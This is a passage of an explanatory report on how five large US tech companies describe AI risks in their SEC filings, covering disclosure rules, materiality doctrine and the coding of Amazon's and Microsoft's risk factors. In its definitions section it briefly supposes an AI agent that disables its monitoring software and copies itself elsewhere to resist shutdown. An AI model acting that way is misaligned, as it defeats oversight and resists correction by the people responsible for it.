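# How Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia describe AI risks to investors

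## What a listed US company must tell investors about risk

Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), Amazon and Nvidia are among the largest companies on the US stock market. All five build or supply frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the chips and data centers that run them. Because the public can buy their shares, US law requires them to publish a yearly account of what could go wrong with the investment, and AI has taken up a growing part of that account since 2022. Readers need some knowledge of the disclosure rules to tell whether these accounts cover only lost sales, lawsuits and bad publicity, or also people using AI to do harm, systems that slip out of their developers' control, and disasters.

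The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees US securities markets, sets the rules on risk disclosure to protect investors. Under these rules, a company has to describe a danger to the public only when that danger could hurt the investment.

### The annual and quarterly reports

A listed US company files its annual report on Form 10-K. Companies as large as these five must file within 60 days of the end of their financial year, and every 10-K follows the same numbered order. The parts that matter most for AI are Item 1A and Item 7. Item 1A contains the risk factors, each of which describes something that could hurt the investment, usually under a bold heading. A risk factor normally links a hazard, such as an AI system producing harmful content, to a consequence, such as fines or lost revenue. In Item 7, management's discussion, executives explain the year's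 results and where they see the business going.

The company files a shorter report, the Form 10-Q, within 40 days of the end of each of the first three quarters. The 10-Q must include any material changes to the risk factors in the last 10-K. Some companies reprint the whole list every quarter, while others print only the changes or state that there are none. A new warning about AI can therefore appear months before the next annual report.

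In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies file a half-yearly report, Form 10-S, instead of quarterly reports, which would remain the default, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Framework for Exchange Act Issuers* (2026). By August 8, 99.5% of more than 170,000 original comment letters opposed the plan, according to an Ohio State University accounting professor's count reported in MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*.

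### What goes into the risk factors

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the descriptive parts of a filing, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make an investment in it "speculative or risky" (quoted from FindLaw's copy of the rule). Each risk needs its own subheading that adequately describes it, so readers can skim the headings to see which risks a company has singled out. The rule discourages listing risks that could apply to any company.

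Item 1A dates from a 2005 SEC rule that brought risk factors into annual and quarterly reports. In a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival and Disclosure*, Paul Atkins recalled supporting the rule. He and the other commissioners expected two or three pages on the risks that most worried management, but got much longer sections that Atkins now calls "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers."

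The SEC tried to shorten the risk factor section in 2020. It changed the standard from the "most significant" risks to "material" ones and told companies to move any generic risks to the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors", as JD Supra's *Snapshot Risk Factor Trends Part 2* explains. It also required a summary if the section was longer than fifteen pages. Many companies kept their long sections and added the summary, and by Atkins' account the risk factors of many large companies grew after the change.

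Companies' risk disclosures were already long when they began adding AI to them. Deloitte and the University of Southern California reviewed the filings of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Their review, *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier* (2024), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, found that 20% of companies disclosed three or more AI-related risks. So many companies write about AI that a reader learns very little from a mention of it in Item 1A. A supermarket chain can warn that AI makes mistakes, but a developer of frontier models has more specific risks to disclose, and Item 105 pushes it to disclose them.

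### What goes into management's discussion

Item 303 of Regulation S-K sets the rules for management's discussion, which is Item 7 of the 10-K, just as Item 105 sets the rules for Item 1A. Management's discussion covers the results of operations, cash and borrowing, and the accounting estimates that need the most judgment. A company must also disclose known trends, events or uncertainties that are "reasonably likely" to have a material effect on its finances, as Deloitte's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations (MD&A)* sets out.

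The SEC's *Management's Discussion and Analysis, Selected Financial Data, and Supplementary Financial Information* (2021) amended the part of Item 303 on trends, and "reasonably likely" is now the threshold throughout. The SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual*, a guide by the agency's staff, still uses the older wording about trends that a company "reasonably expects" to matter.

This makes Item 7 narrower than Item 1A. A risk factor can describe something that has never happened and perhaps never will. Item 303 concerns what management already knows about and considers reasonably likely to affect the accounts, such as the rising cost of data centers. An AI-enabled attack on a power grid would normally appear in Item 7 only if management had a specific reason to expect it. If a hazard appears in the risk factors but not in management's discussion, executives probably consider it possible but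 do not yet see it affecting the company's finances.

### What counts as material

Both rules depend on the meaning of "material", and the standard definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). TSC had agreed to sell its assets to National Industries, which already owned 34% of its voting shares. Northway, a TSC shareholder, complained that the document asking shareholders to approve the deal left out facts about National's control of TSC and about the price.

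The appeals court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court rejected that standard as too low, because managers afraid of being sued would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information." It held instead that a missing fact is material only if it *would*, with "substantial likelihood", matter to a reasonable shareholder who was choosing how to vote. In other words, the fact must be likely to alter the "total mix" of available information significantly, but it need not be likely to change the shareholder's vote.

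The document had already disclosed National's 34% stake and its five nominees on TSC's ten-member board. The Supreme Court therefore could not say that the further facts about who chaired the board and its executive committee were so obviously important that Northway should win without a trial. An AI company that has published a detailed account of its models' dangers on its website could similarly argue that repeating it in the 10-K would add little to the total mix of information.

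Twelve years later, in *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the definition to Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against fraud in buying and selling securities. Before merging, Basic had publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger. It argued that merger talks become material only once the parties agree on price and structure. The Court rejected that test, reasoning that investors can understand that a deal may fall through, and that a fact about an uncertain event may matter to them well before the event is certain.

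For uncertain events, the Court used an older appeals-court formula that weighs the "indicated probability" of the event against its "anticipated magnitude", in light of everything the company does. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong reprints the passage.

Suppose a company worth $2 trillion faces two AI risks. One is a copyright suit with a 50% chance of costing $2 billion, an expected loss of $1 billion. The other is a 1-in-1,000 chance of an AI disaster that would wipe out half the company's value, or $1 trillion. The expected loss is again $1 billion, so on this arithmetic the disaster deserves as much attention as the lawsuit. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 100,000, the expected loss would fall to $10 million, which is negligible for a company of that size.

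Courts do not multiply the figures out like this, and no fixed sum marks the point where a risk becomes material. For AI, the answer can depend on a probability that nobody knows how to measure, so two honest companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same danger. Magnitude means the size of the event for the company and its investors, so an AI disaster that killed thousands of people would count through the lawsuits, new laws and loss of trust that followed. If the losses fell almost entirely on outsiders and the company escaped blame, the test might give the disaster little weight.

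### How a warning also protects the company

Risk factors can also help protect a company from lawsuits over its forecasts. Companies often make forward-looking statements, such as revenue forecasts or product plans, and shareholders sometimes sue when these turn out wrong. Congress limited such suits in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. The act protects a forecast if the company labels it as forward-looking and includes "meaningful cautionary statements" naming important factors that could make results differ. It also protects a forecast if shareholders cannot prove that the person who made it actually knew it was false. Courts have developed a similar doctrine, called "bespeaks caution".

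Suppose a company predicts that AI will increase its cloud revenue next year, and its 10-K warns that customers may leave if its models produce harmful output. This happens, and the share price drops. When shareholders sue over the prediction, the company's lawyers will cite the warning in its defense. A vague, boilerplate warning may not protect the company, which gives companies a reason to be specific. They have an even clearer reason to list every risk, because they cannot defend themselves in court by citing one they left out.

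The protection has limits, and two of the five companies have run into them. Meta, then called Facebook, warned in its 10-K for 2016 that improper access to user data could damage its business. Shareholders alleged that it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. At the Supreme Court, the Department of Justice argued in a brief that the shareholders had plausibly alleged that the risk factors were false or misleading. The Court dismissed the case in November 2024 without deciding it, and the suit went ahead. Alphabet lost a similar argument on appeal in 2021. Its 10-Qs had reported no material changes to its risk factors after it discovered a privacy flaw in its social network, Google+. A company therefore takes a legal risk when it writes that its AI systems "could" cause a harm that they have already caused.

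The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that private investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a pure omission, even when Item 303 required the disclosure. They must point to a statement that the omission made misleading. The SEC can still enforce its own rules. Stricter liability applies to prospectuses, the documents that companies issue when they first sell shares to the public.

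All this limits what a reader can infer from the warnings. A company may warn about rogue AI because its directors are worried, or because a lawyer wanted to list every conceivable event. It may omit the warning because management thinks the danger is remote, or because the danger is too hard to describe in words that would help in court. Specific detail is better evidence than a mere mention. So is a change in wording from one year to the next, because someone had to decide to make it.

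Atkins has asked whether risk factors exist mainly to inform investors or to defend companies. If the purpose is to inform, he has suggested that companies could refer to a standard list of common risks kept outside the annual report. If the purpose is defense, he has suggested that the SEC could shield companies that leave out the effects of well-publicized events likely to affect most businesses. Either change might reduce what 10-Ks contain about AI, particularly on regulation, which Atkins gives as an example of a common risk. Neither change is in force. The SEC's November 2026 proposal on Regulation S-K deals with executive pay, and existing disclosure requirements remain in effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

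### Words for the kinds of harm

Item 105 has no categories for the harms that AI researchers worry about, so comparing the companies requires some definitions from outside it.

*Misuse* means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, such as a fraudster who has a chatbot write thousands of convincing emails from a fake bank. *Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions in ways they cannot reliably stop or correct. For example, an AI agent told to cut a computing bill might disable the software monitoring it and copy itself elsewhere when engineers try to shut it down.

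*Catastrophic harm* is the death or injury of many people, or society-wide damage, that AI causes or enables. For example, a model might help a terrorist group make a pathogen that kills thousands. (California law defines catastrophic risk separately, with numerical thresholds.) *External harm* is harm to people other than the company and its shareholders. For example, a patient might follow a chatbot's wrong advice about a dose and end up in the hospital.

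These categories overlap. The pathogen attack is misuse, catastrophic and external. An agent that deletes its developer's records and cannot be stopped is a loss of control, though the harm may affect only the developer. An ordinary error, such as the wrong dose, is external harm but neither misuse nor loss of control. Risk factors often mention external harm only as a step toward a fine or a lost customer, but this still counts as a mention.

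### Which report covers which year

The comparison covers the 10-Ks labeled 2022 through 2025, along with newer filings from 2026. The same label can cover different periods because the companies end their financial years at different times. Microsoft's year ends in June and Nvidia's on the last Sunday in January, while Alphabet, Amazon and Meta use the calendar year.

| Label | Microsoft | Nvidia | Alphabet, Amazon and Meta |
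|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Year to June 30, 2022; filed July 2022 | Year to January 30, 2022; filed March 2022 | Year to December 31, 2022; filed February 2023 |
| 2023 | Year to June 30, 2023; filed July 2023 | Year to January 29, 2023; filed February 2023 | Year to December 31, 2023; filed January–February 2024 |
| 2024 | Year to June 30, 2024; filed July 2024 | Year to January 28, 2024; filed February 2024 | Year to December 31, 2024; filed January–February 2025 |
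| 2025 | Year to June 30, 2025; filed July 2025 | Year to January 26, 2025; filed February 2025 | Year to December 31, 2025; filed January–February 2026 |
| 2026 | Year to June 30, 2026; filed summer 2026 | Year to January 25, 2026; filed February 2026 | Due in early 2027 |
| Latest 10-Q | Quarter to September 30, 2026 | Quarter to late October 2026 | Quarter to September 30, 2026 |

The first row includes reports filed before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Microsoft and Nvidia filed their "2022" reports months before the release. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta filed theirs about two months after it, when technology companies were being asked about chatbots. A reader who compares the five reports by label could easily mistake this difference in timing for a difference in candor. Nvidia's fiscal years also run almost a year ahead of the calendar, so its fiscal 2023 report,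 filed in February 2023, is the one to compare with the calendar-2022 reports of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. The filing date is a safer guide than the label to how a company reacted to an event.

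## Finding and classifying the AI passages, worked through on Amazon's reports

Item 1A of Amazon's *Form 10-K* for 2025, filed in February 2026, lists 24 risk factors. None of their headings mentions AI, but the words "artificial intelligence" occur in 16 sentences and bullet points, spread across warnings about competitors, copyright, hackers, staff and chips.

The same procedure works for finding and comparing such passages at all five companies:

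1. Download the 10-K from EDGAR, the SEC's public database, and check on the cover which financial year it covers.
2. Search Item 1A and Item 7 for AI terms.
3. Copy out every sentence or bullet point that contains one, along with the heading above it.
4. Split each passage into a hazard and a consequence.
5. Code it by kind of harm.
6. Compare the passages with those in the previous report, and note what the company added, cut or reworded.

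### Getting the text and searching it

The official filing is a better source than a copy, because copies can introduce errors. Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*, a web page for investors, reprints Amazon's risk factors and highlights changes from the previous year. Its copy of the 2025 text puts several paragraphs from Item 1C, the 10-K's cybersecurity section, under the heading of Item 1A. One sentence in those paragraphs mentions AI, so a count based on the dashboard would be one too high. The dashboard also prints the previous year's version beside some sentences where the only difference is a stray page number. It is adequate for a first look, but any change it highlights needs checking against the filings.

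*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI in 10-Ks, provides a ready-made list of search terms, ranging from "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" to "chatbot" and "deepfake". A search of more than 30,000 filings for these terms produced over 110,000 matches. The researchers read a random 385 of them and found only two that had nothing to do with AI, so the terms rarely pick up irrelevant sentences. They did not check how many relevant sentences the terms miss, and the list omits terms such as "algorithm", "autonomous" and "large language model". The team has also published a web tool that extracts matching sentences from filings into a spreadsheet.

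Amazon spells out "artificial intelligence", so a search for that phrase finds all 16 AI passages in Item 1A, while a search for "AI" finds none of them. In the sections on Amazon's business, risks and results, the abbreviation appears only in the name of AI Fund, an investment firm where Amazon director Andrew Ng is managing general partner. A search for "ai" that ignores capitalization and word boundaries is even less useful, because it also matches "retail".

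Item 7 contains far fewer AI passages. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found 91% of all AI mentions in Item 1, where companies describe their business, and Item 1A. Item 7 is still worth searching because it has a higher threshold for disclosure.

### From sentences to hazards and consequences

Some of Amazon's sentences split easily into a hazard and a consequence. In the risk factor on intellectual property, Amazon warns that its and its customers' "development and use of artificial intelligence" may lead to more claims of infringement, including claims over the unauthorized use of other people's technology or content. The hazard is developing or using AI in a way that provokes such claims, and the consequence is the claims. Earlier in the same risk factor, Amazon lists what can result from infringement claims, such as damages, injunctions and payments for licenses.

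Other sentences make sense only with the text around them. In its risk factor on data loss, Amazon warns that its security measures may fail or that someone may get around them, "including by use of developing technologies such as artificial intelligence". The consequences of this hazard appear at the top of the same risk factor, where Amazon lists exposure of its own or its customers' information, lawsuits, action by regulators and lost customers. A sensible rule is to take a missing consequence from the same risk factor, but never from a different one. Bullet points also make sense only with the sentence that introduces them. For example, public opinion of Amazon's AI is one item in a long list, introduced as things that make its sales and operating results fluctuate.

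Coding takes more judgment. Each passage below has one main label (commercial, legal, reputational or security) and a further label if it involves misuse, loss of control, catastrophic harm or external harm. Ideally, two people should code the passages separately and compare results, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did with sentences from 50 companies. Their two coders agreed on 90% of decisions about legal risk, 93% about societal risk and 95.5% about reputational risk, but only 82% about competitive risk. They also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.80 or above for legal and societal risks, 0.75 for reputational risks and 0.60 for competitive risks. Small differences between companies in the number of "commercial" passages therefore mean little.

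These are all the AI passages in Item 1A of Amazon's report for 2025:

| Risk factor | Hazard | Consequence | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | AI and other new technologies increase competition | Lost business, higher spending, lower prices | Commercial |
| Competition | AI makes it easier for new firms to enter the market and for shoppers to compare offers | Lost business, higher spending, lower prices | Commercial |
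| New products and technologies | AI and automation bring smaller benefits than Amazon expects | Amazon does not recover its investment and may have to write it off | Commercial |
| Intellectual property | Amazon or its customers develop or use AI in ways that provoke claims, for example over other people's content | More infringement claims and other claims | Legal |
| Strain of expansion | Amazon adopts AI while expanding an already complex business | Strain on managers, systems and financial controls; slower growth | Commercial |
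| Fluctuating results | Use of AI products and services changes | Sales and operating results fluctuate | Commercial |
| Fluctuating results | Public opinion of Amazon's AI and automation changes | Sales and operating results fluctuate | Reputational |
| Data loss and security | Amazon relies on other companies' technology, including AI | Exposed data, lawsuits, lost customers | Security; external harm |
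| Data loss and security | Someone uses AI to get around Amazon's security | Exposed data, lawsuits, lost customers | Security; misuse; external harm |
| Key staff | Other companies compete for AI specialists | Amazon cannot hire or keep the people it needs | Commercial |
| Suppliers | Amazon depends on a few suppliers of AI chips | Amazon may be unable to find alternatives in time | Commercial |
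| Suppliers | AI chips are in short supply | Amazon is less able to develop and run AI services | Commercial |
| Share price | Conditions or trends in AI change | The share price swings | Commercial |
| Regulation | Governments pass laws specifically on AI | Higher costs, fines, forced changes to the business | Legal |
| Regulation | It is unclear how existing laws, such as those on libel and privacy, apply to AI | Higher costs, fines, forced changes to the business | Legal |
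| Lawsuits and investigations | People or governments bring claims over goods and services, including AI services | Legal costs, damages, orders to change or withdraw products | Legal |

Nine of the 16 passages are commercial, four are legal, two are about security and one is about reputation. None involves loss of control or catastrophic harm.

The only misuse Amazon describes is an attacker using AI to get past its defenses, with Amazon and its customers as the victims. Amazon does not raise the possibility that the attacker might be using a model it built or rents out through Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. No passage describes an Amazon AI system giving dangerous advice, discriminating against someone or acting without permission. The passage on lawsuits comes closest. Amazon lists AI services there among the things people may sue over, but does not explain what those services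 might have done wrong.

Some of the labels are debatable. The infringement passage could count as external harm, since an AI developer that uses an author's books without permission harms the author. It has only the legal label here because Amazon describes the claims it might face but not any injury to the people making them. A coder who applied the external harm label more broadly would find three such passages instead of two.

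One way to judge how much a passage is about AI is to delete the AI words and check whether the warning still makes sense. In 14 of Amazon's 16 passages, the warning stays much the same. For example, Amazon's share price would still depend on trends in the internet and in its industries, and the company would still struggle to hire software engineers. Only the warnings about infringement claims and a shortage of AI chips stop making sense without AI.

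### What Amazon changed between 2023 and 2025

Amazon's 10-K for 2023, filed in early 2024, has the same 19 risk factors on business and operations as the report for 2025. The earlier version mentions AI in five passages, on competition, infringement claims, public opinion and (twice) the supply of chips. The later version mentions it in 13. In the legal part of the 2023 report, Amazon already listed AI among the services that specific laws govern.

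Amazon made all eight additions by inserting a mention of AI into an existing sentence. In 2023 it wrote that the internet makes it easier for competitors to enter the market, and by 2025 it had changed this to "the internet and other technologies including artificial intelligence". It added a parenthesis about AI and automation to its warning that newer activities might not pay off, and added the clause about AI to the end of its warning that someone might circumvent its security. The other five insertions concern outside suppliers' technology, the strain of expansion, hiring, customers' use of AI and the share price.

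Amazon evidently chose to mention AI in eight more places, which is some evidence that it takes AI more seriously as a business matter. Six of the additions are commercial. The other two are in the risk factor on data loss and add kinds of harm that were missing from the earlier AI passages. Both cover security and external harm, and the clause about getting around Amazon's security also covers misuse. The two warnings that depend on AI for their meaning were already in the report for 2023.

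Two rewordings would not show up in a count. The infringement warning used to cover the "use" of AI and now covers its "development and use", so it clearly extends to building models as well as running them. In 2023, the bullet point on public opinion referred to social or ethical issues related to Amazon's AI. By 2025, it referred to opinions about Amazon's positions on social or ethical issues and, separately, about its AI and automation. The new version is broader, but it no longer presents AI as a source of ethical issues.

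The most useful change for interpreting these passages is in the introduction to Item 1A, which does not mention AI. By 2025 Amazon had added that "references to past events are provided by way of example only" and are not a complete list or a representation about whether the things it warns of have already happened. This seems to be a precaution against the kind of lawsuits Facebook and Alphabet faced over risks they had described as hypothetical, though Amazon gives no reason for it. Given this disclaimer, the word "may" in Amazon's AI warnings does not imply that the event has yet to occur.

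Amazon could have made any of these changes partway through the two-year gap, in the 10-K for 2024 or in a quarterly report. Its 10-Qs can be used to date the changes more closely because Amazon reprints the risk factors in them at length. In Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the first quarter, Item 1A starts on page 33 and the next item on page 44, so it is about as long as in the annual report.

### Where a word search misleads

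The AI passages have to be found by reading, because a search for the names of harms can miss them and return unrelated sentences. In Item 1A of Amazon's report, the word "misuse" occurs twice, both times in one sentence about Amazon losing control of data. The only passage about the misuse of AI comes later in the same paragraph. It describes an attacker getting around Amazon's security and does not contain the word "misuse".

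Searching for "control" returns more irrelevant matches. Amazon uses the word when discussing software that restricts access to films and books, foreign ownership of Indian companies, and its own bookkeeping. Its warning about a "lack of control" refers to newly acquired businesses that it has been slow to integrate. At Alphabet and Meta, whose founders own shares with extra votes, the same search also finds passages about who controls the company.

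Amazon does not use the word "catastrophic" in Item 1A. It refers five times to "natural or human-caused disasters", each time including public health crises among them. An epidemic started with the help of an AI model would fit that description. But Amazon mentions disasters because they disrupt demand, deliveries, supplies and computer systems, and it never connects them with AI. A passage about disasters should be classified as describing catastrophic AI harm only if it attributes them to AI. The same rule applies to passages in which other companies describe earthquakes and storms as "catastrophic".

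A search for AI terms can also miss a relevant risk. One of Amazon's risk factors covers claims over injuries or deaths caused by its products, and it contains no AI term. But Amazon mentions in Item 7 that it is developing autonomous vehicles for ride-hailing. If one of them hit a pedestrian, the product liability warning would be the obvious one to cite. Finding such passages requires reading all of Item 1A at least once, about eleven pages in Amazon's case. They are best kept on a separate list, because including them in the AI count would imply that Amazon wrote a warning about AI when it did not.

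Passages about spending create the opposite problem. Six sentences in Amazon's Item 7 contain an AI term. In three, Amazon expects to spend or invest more on AI, and in two it presents AI or machine learning as an opportunity. The sixth lists AI adoption among several hard-to-predict influences on Amazon's results. Including all six would raise Amazon's total from 16 to 22, although only the sixth resembles a risk. A company could therefore appear more worried about AI because it was buying more data centers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues had a similar problem even within the risk factors, and discarded 51 of the 495 sentences they had selected for coding because they were headings or vague remarks that described no risk.

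### How Amazon compares with other companies

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues provide the best baseline for these counts. They found that among more than 7,000 companies, the share that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% in the reports for 2020 to 43% in those for 2024. The share grew sevenfold between the reports for 2022 and 2024, so it must have been only about 6% in 2022, and nearly all the growth came after the release of ChatGPT.

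Far fewer companies mention AI when they describe their business, though that share roughly doubled, from 12% to nearly 25%. In the reports for 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI in the risk factors but not in the business section, while only 7% did the reverse. The researchers suggest that the difference may be due to pressure from the SEC, which had been penalizing companies for "AI washing", meaning exaggerated claims about their use of AI. The legal protection that warnings offer is probably another reason. A bank that boasts about its AI has to be able to support the claim, but it can add a sentence about AI risk with almost no downside.

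Disclosure is even more common among large companies. The Autonomy Institute, a British think tank, counted 380 companies in the S&P 500 that disclosed AI as a risk, about three-quarters of the index. The Maastricht study's figure of 43% is lower largely because its sample also includes thousands of small companies and investment funds.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues hand-coded passages from the 2024 reports of 50 companies to find out what the companies were warning about. They chose 20 companies at random, 20 that had just begun to mention AI and did so only as a risk, and the ten largest US technology companies, which include all five discussed here. The ten technology companies contributed 42% of the 495 sentences, or about 21 each. Amazon's report a year later has fewer, with 16 passages, but the counts are not strictly comparable because the researchers may have divided bullet points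 differently.

Legal and competitive risks were the most common in all three groups. For risks to society, the researchers borrowed categories from the MIT AI Risk Taxonomy, which draws on more than 60 earlier frameworks. One of its categories combines cyberattacks, the development or use of weapons, and mass harm, and 27 of the 50 companies had at least one passage in it. The category includes routine warnings that criminals are using AI to improve their cyberattacks. The energy technology company Baker Hughes, for example, warned that attacks would become more frequent as attackers adopted tools such as AI. The category is so broad that the figure does not show how many companies had catastrophic harm in mind, which is a good reason to code misuse and catastrophe separately.

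The researchers found no passages on dangerous AI capabilities or on the risks of several AI systems interacting. Their breakdown also has no entry for AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human values, the category closest to loss of control. By that standard, it was normal that Amazon's next report didn't mention loss of control.

They also found generic wording in every group, but this was an impression from reading that they did not measure. The large technology companies often attributed harm to other people's misuse or faulty data and rarely acknowledged their own part in it. When they mentioned the limitations of their systems, they usually used general or hypothetical terms. Amazon's passage about attackers fits this pattern.

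Some companies were more specific. Cognizant, an IT services company, warned that testing new AI applications for security, accuracy and bias is complex and expensive, and could reduce its profit margins. An investor who reads this learns what might go wrong with the product, what the company must do about it and where the cost would show up. Amazon sells AI services to businesses and governments through AWS, but has no comparable warning in its risk factors for 2025.

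## How Microsoft and Alphabet word their AI risk factors

Microsoft and Alphabet each have a risk factor about AI itself, and the two headings are almost identical. Microsoft's begins "Issues in the development, deployment, and use of AI", and Alphabet's leaves out "deployment". Both companies go on to warn of harm to their reputation and of legal liability. They also mention AI in warnings about other risks, which is where most of Amazon's mentions of AI appear.

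In the headings, the companies mention only risks to themselves. They describe risks to other people in the text underneath and in their risk factors on cloud services, cyberattacks, harmful content and new laws.

### The warnings before ChatGPT

Microsoft introduced its AI risk factor in its report for fiscal 2018, about four years before ChatGPT's release, under a heading about the use of AI in its products. It warned that algorithms may be flawed and their data insufficient or biased, which could undermine the predictions and decisions AI applications produce. It added that AI products might damage its brand if their effects on human rights, privacy or employment caused controversy. Its fiscal 2022 report, filed four months before ChatGPT's release, still included much the same warning.

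That warning fit software that sorts and predicts, such as a program that learned from biased records how to rank job applicants. It did not cover systems that write text or act on their own.

Alphabet started with a single sentence about AI, which it added in its report for 2018 to its risk factor on investment in new businesses. It warned that products using AI and machine learning could raise ethical, technological and legal challenges and so damage its brands. Alphabet has since given AI its own risk factor, but a version of the sentence is still in its *Form 10-K* for 2025, filed in early 2026.

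ChatGPT therefore cannot explain why these two companies warn about AI at all. It may explain much of what they have added since.

### Microsoft's text in July 2025

In Microsoft's *Form 10-K* for fiscal 2025, filed in July 2025, the AI risk factor had grown into a long paragraph. It still included flawed algorithms, biased datasets and the sentence about human rights, privacy and employment. Microsoft now also warned that AI-generated content may be "offensive, illegal, inaccurate, or otherwise harmful".

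In the next sentence, Microsoft warned that poor development or deployment of AI "by Microsoft or others" could result in incidents that put people off AI products, "cause harm to individuals, customers, or society", or stop Microsoft's products working as intended. The words "or others" matter because Microsoft could lose sales over other companies' mistakes. For example, if another company's medical chatbot gave patients dangerous advice, hospitals might cancel orders for Microsoft's AI as well.

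Microsoft did not explain what it meant by "society", a very broad word that could refer to the spread of false news, the loss of many jobs or an attack on a power grid. Microsoft clearly mentions external harm in the sentence, but does not say that the harm could be catastrophic.

Microsoft also warned that people may have to review some of what goes into and comes out of AI systems, including "agentic AI systems that can take actions autonomously". These systems, called agents, carry out tasks such as sending emails or changing files. Microsoft did not say what an agent might do if nobody reviewed its work, or what this would cost the company. The warning could mean that human review may be expensive, which would make agents less attractive to customers who want to save labor, or that agents may do damage without it.

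Two of the most striking elements of the 2026 text, harm to society and human oversight of agents, had already appeared a year earlier.

### What Microsoft changed over the next year

Microsoft reprints its risk factors in its 10-Qs, so readers can date many of the changes to within a few months. The table compares the fiscal 2025 report with Microsoft's *Forms 10-Q* for the quarters ending in December 2025 and March 2026, and its *Form 10-K* for fiscal 2026, filed in summer 2026.

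| Subject | Fiscal 2025 report | Quarter to December 2025 | Quarter to March 2026 | Fiscal 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to individuals, customers or society | Present | Same | Same | Same |
| Oversight of agents | Human review may be necessary | Adds "other forms of human oversight" | Same | Same |
| Companion systems | Absent | Users may come to depend on them in a harmful way | Same | Same |
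| Incidents involving Microsoft's AI | Hypothetical | Hypothetical | Hypothetical | Microsoft has "experienced" them |
| OpenAI in the AI risk factor | Named | Named | Named | Not named |
| Attackers who use AI | One general sentence | Same | Several specific uses | More uses added |
| AI systems as a way in for attackers | Generative AI in Microsoft's own systems | Adds other companies' systems | Adds autonomous agents | Same |

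By the December quarter, Microsoft had added a warning that users may come to depend on "companion or highly-personalized AI systems" in a way that harms them. These are chatbots that act as a friend or adapt closely to one person. Such dependence is one of the few AI hazards in the filings that could occur without an attack or a malfunction. Microsoft did not say whether it counts any of its own products as companions.

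Legislation may have partly prompted the sentence. In the same 10-Q, Microsoft added AI companions and "digital replicas" (imitations of real people) to its list of subjects that AI laws cover. It also added a reference to more scrutiny from regulators and lawmakers.

By December, Microsoft had also broadened the risk factor to cover more kinds of failure. In July 2025, it attributed its AI risks to intellectual property, privacy and other claims about "AI training and outputs". It then added the capabilities of AI models, "system behavior" and product liability, the area of law that can make manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products. A lawsuit over what an agent did, rather than what a chatbot wrote, would fit the new wording better than the old. Microsoft also expanded its reference to AI's broad impacts on society, which it now says may be "broad or uneven" and may fall on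 "vulnerable groups".

In its fiscal 2026 report, Microsoft warns that "conversational or emotionally engaging AI systems" may present distinct risks for children and adolescents. The warning is in the risk factor on abuse of its platforms, which did not include it in the March 10-Q. Microsoft lists fines, liability and damage to its reputation as the consequences of failing to comply with the rules that protect children.

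Microsoft made a small change to its passage on climate goals, which did not mention AI in the fiscal 2025 report. By March 2026, Microsoft had written that AI "has and may continue to raise energy use and emissions", and by summer it had changed "may" to "will likely". As a result, Microsoft may miss its own targets and face claims or penalties.

### From "if" to "we have experienced"

The most important change came at the end of the AI risk factor. Through the March 10-Q, Microsoft described what would happen if the AI it offered had unintended consequences, if customers used it in unintended ways, or if it went against Microsoft's responsible AI policies. In the fiscal 2026 report, Microsoft says "we have experienced, and expect to continue to experience" all three.

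Microsoft gives no examples or numbers, and does not say how serious the incidents were. One offensive picture from an image generator would make the sentence true, as would an agent deleting a customer's files. Any company with hundreds of millions of users could probably say the same, so the admission is weak evidence about how dangerous Microsoft's products are, though it much more strongly suggests that Microsoft no longer wants to describe these events as hypothetical.

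Microsoft's risk factor on cyberattacks is far more detailed than anything in its AI risk factor. It describes how attackers associated with a foreign government guessed the password of an old test account in late November 2023, used it to reach Microsoft email accounts, and then got into some of the company's source code and internal systems. Microsoft had already disclosed this attack to the SEC in January 2024.

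One likely reason for the new wording is that Facebook and Alphabet were sued over warnings they had worded as hypothetical. Consistent with this explanation, Microsoft has included the same disclaimer about past events as Amazon since the December 10-Q, so the word "may" in its companion warning does not imply that no user has yet come to harm. Microsoft also describes the statements in Item 1A as its "beliefs and opinions", which may make them harder to challenge in court as false.

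Microsoft makes a second, shorter admission in its risk factor on quality. It used to write that its "software products and services" have had problems with quality or reliability. In the fiscal 2026 report, the sentence begins "Our AI and other software products and services".

Microsoft also rewrote the opening of its AI risk factor. It cut a sentence about a future in which AI makes customers more productive "in their work and personal lives", and another that compared AI with "many innovations". It now says that the growing scale and adoption of AI "amplifies challenges". It also changed a warning that "AI algorithms or training methodologies may be flawed" to refer to "our AI models" and the methods used to train them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that large technology companies rarely acknowledged their own part in AI harms. Microsoft acknowledges its part slightly more by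 writing "our AI" instead of "AI".

### What became of OpenAI

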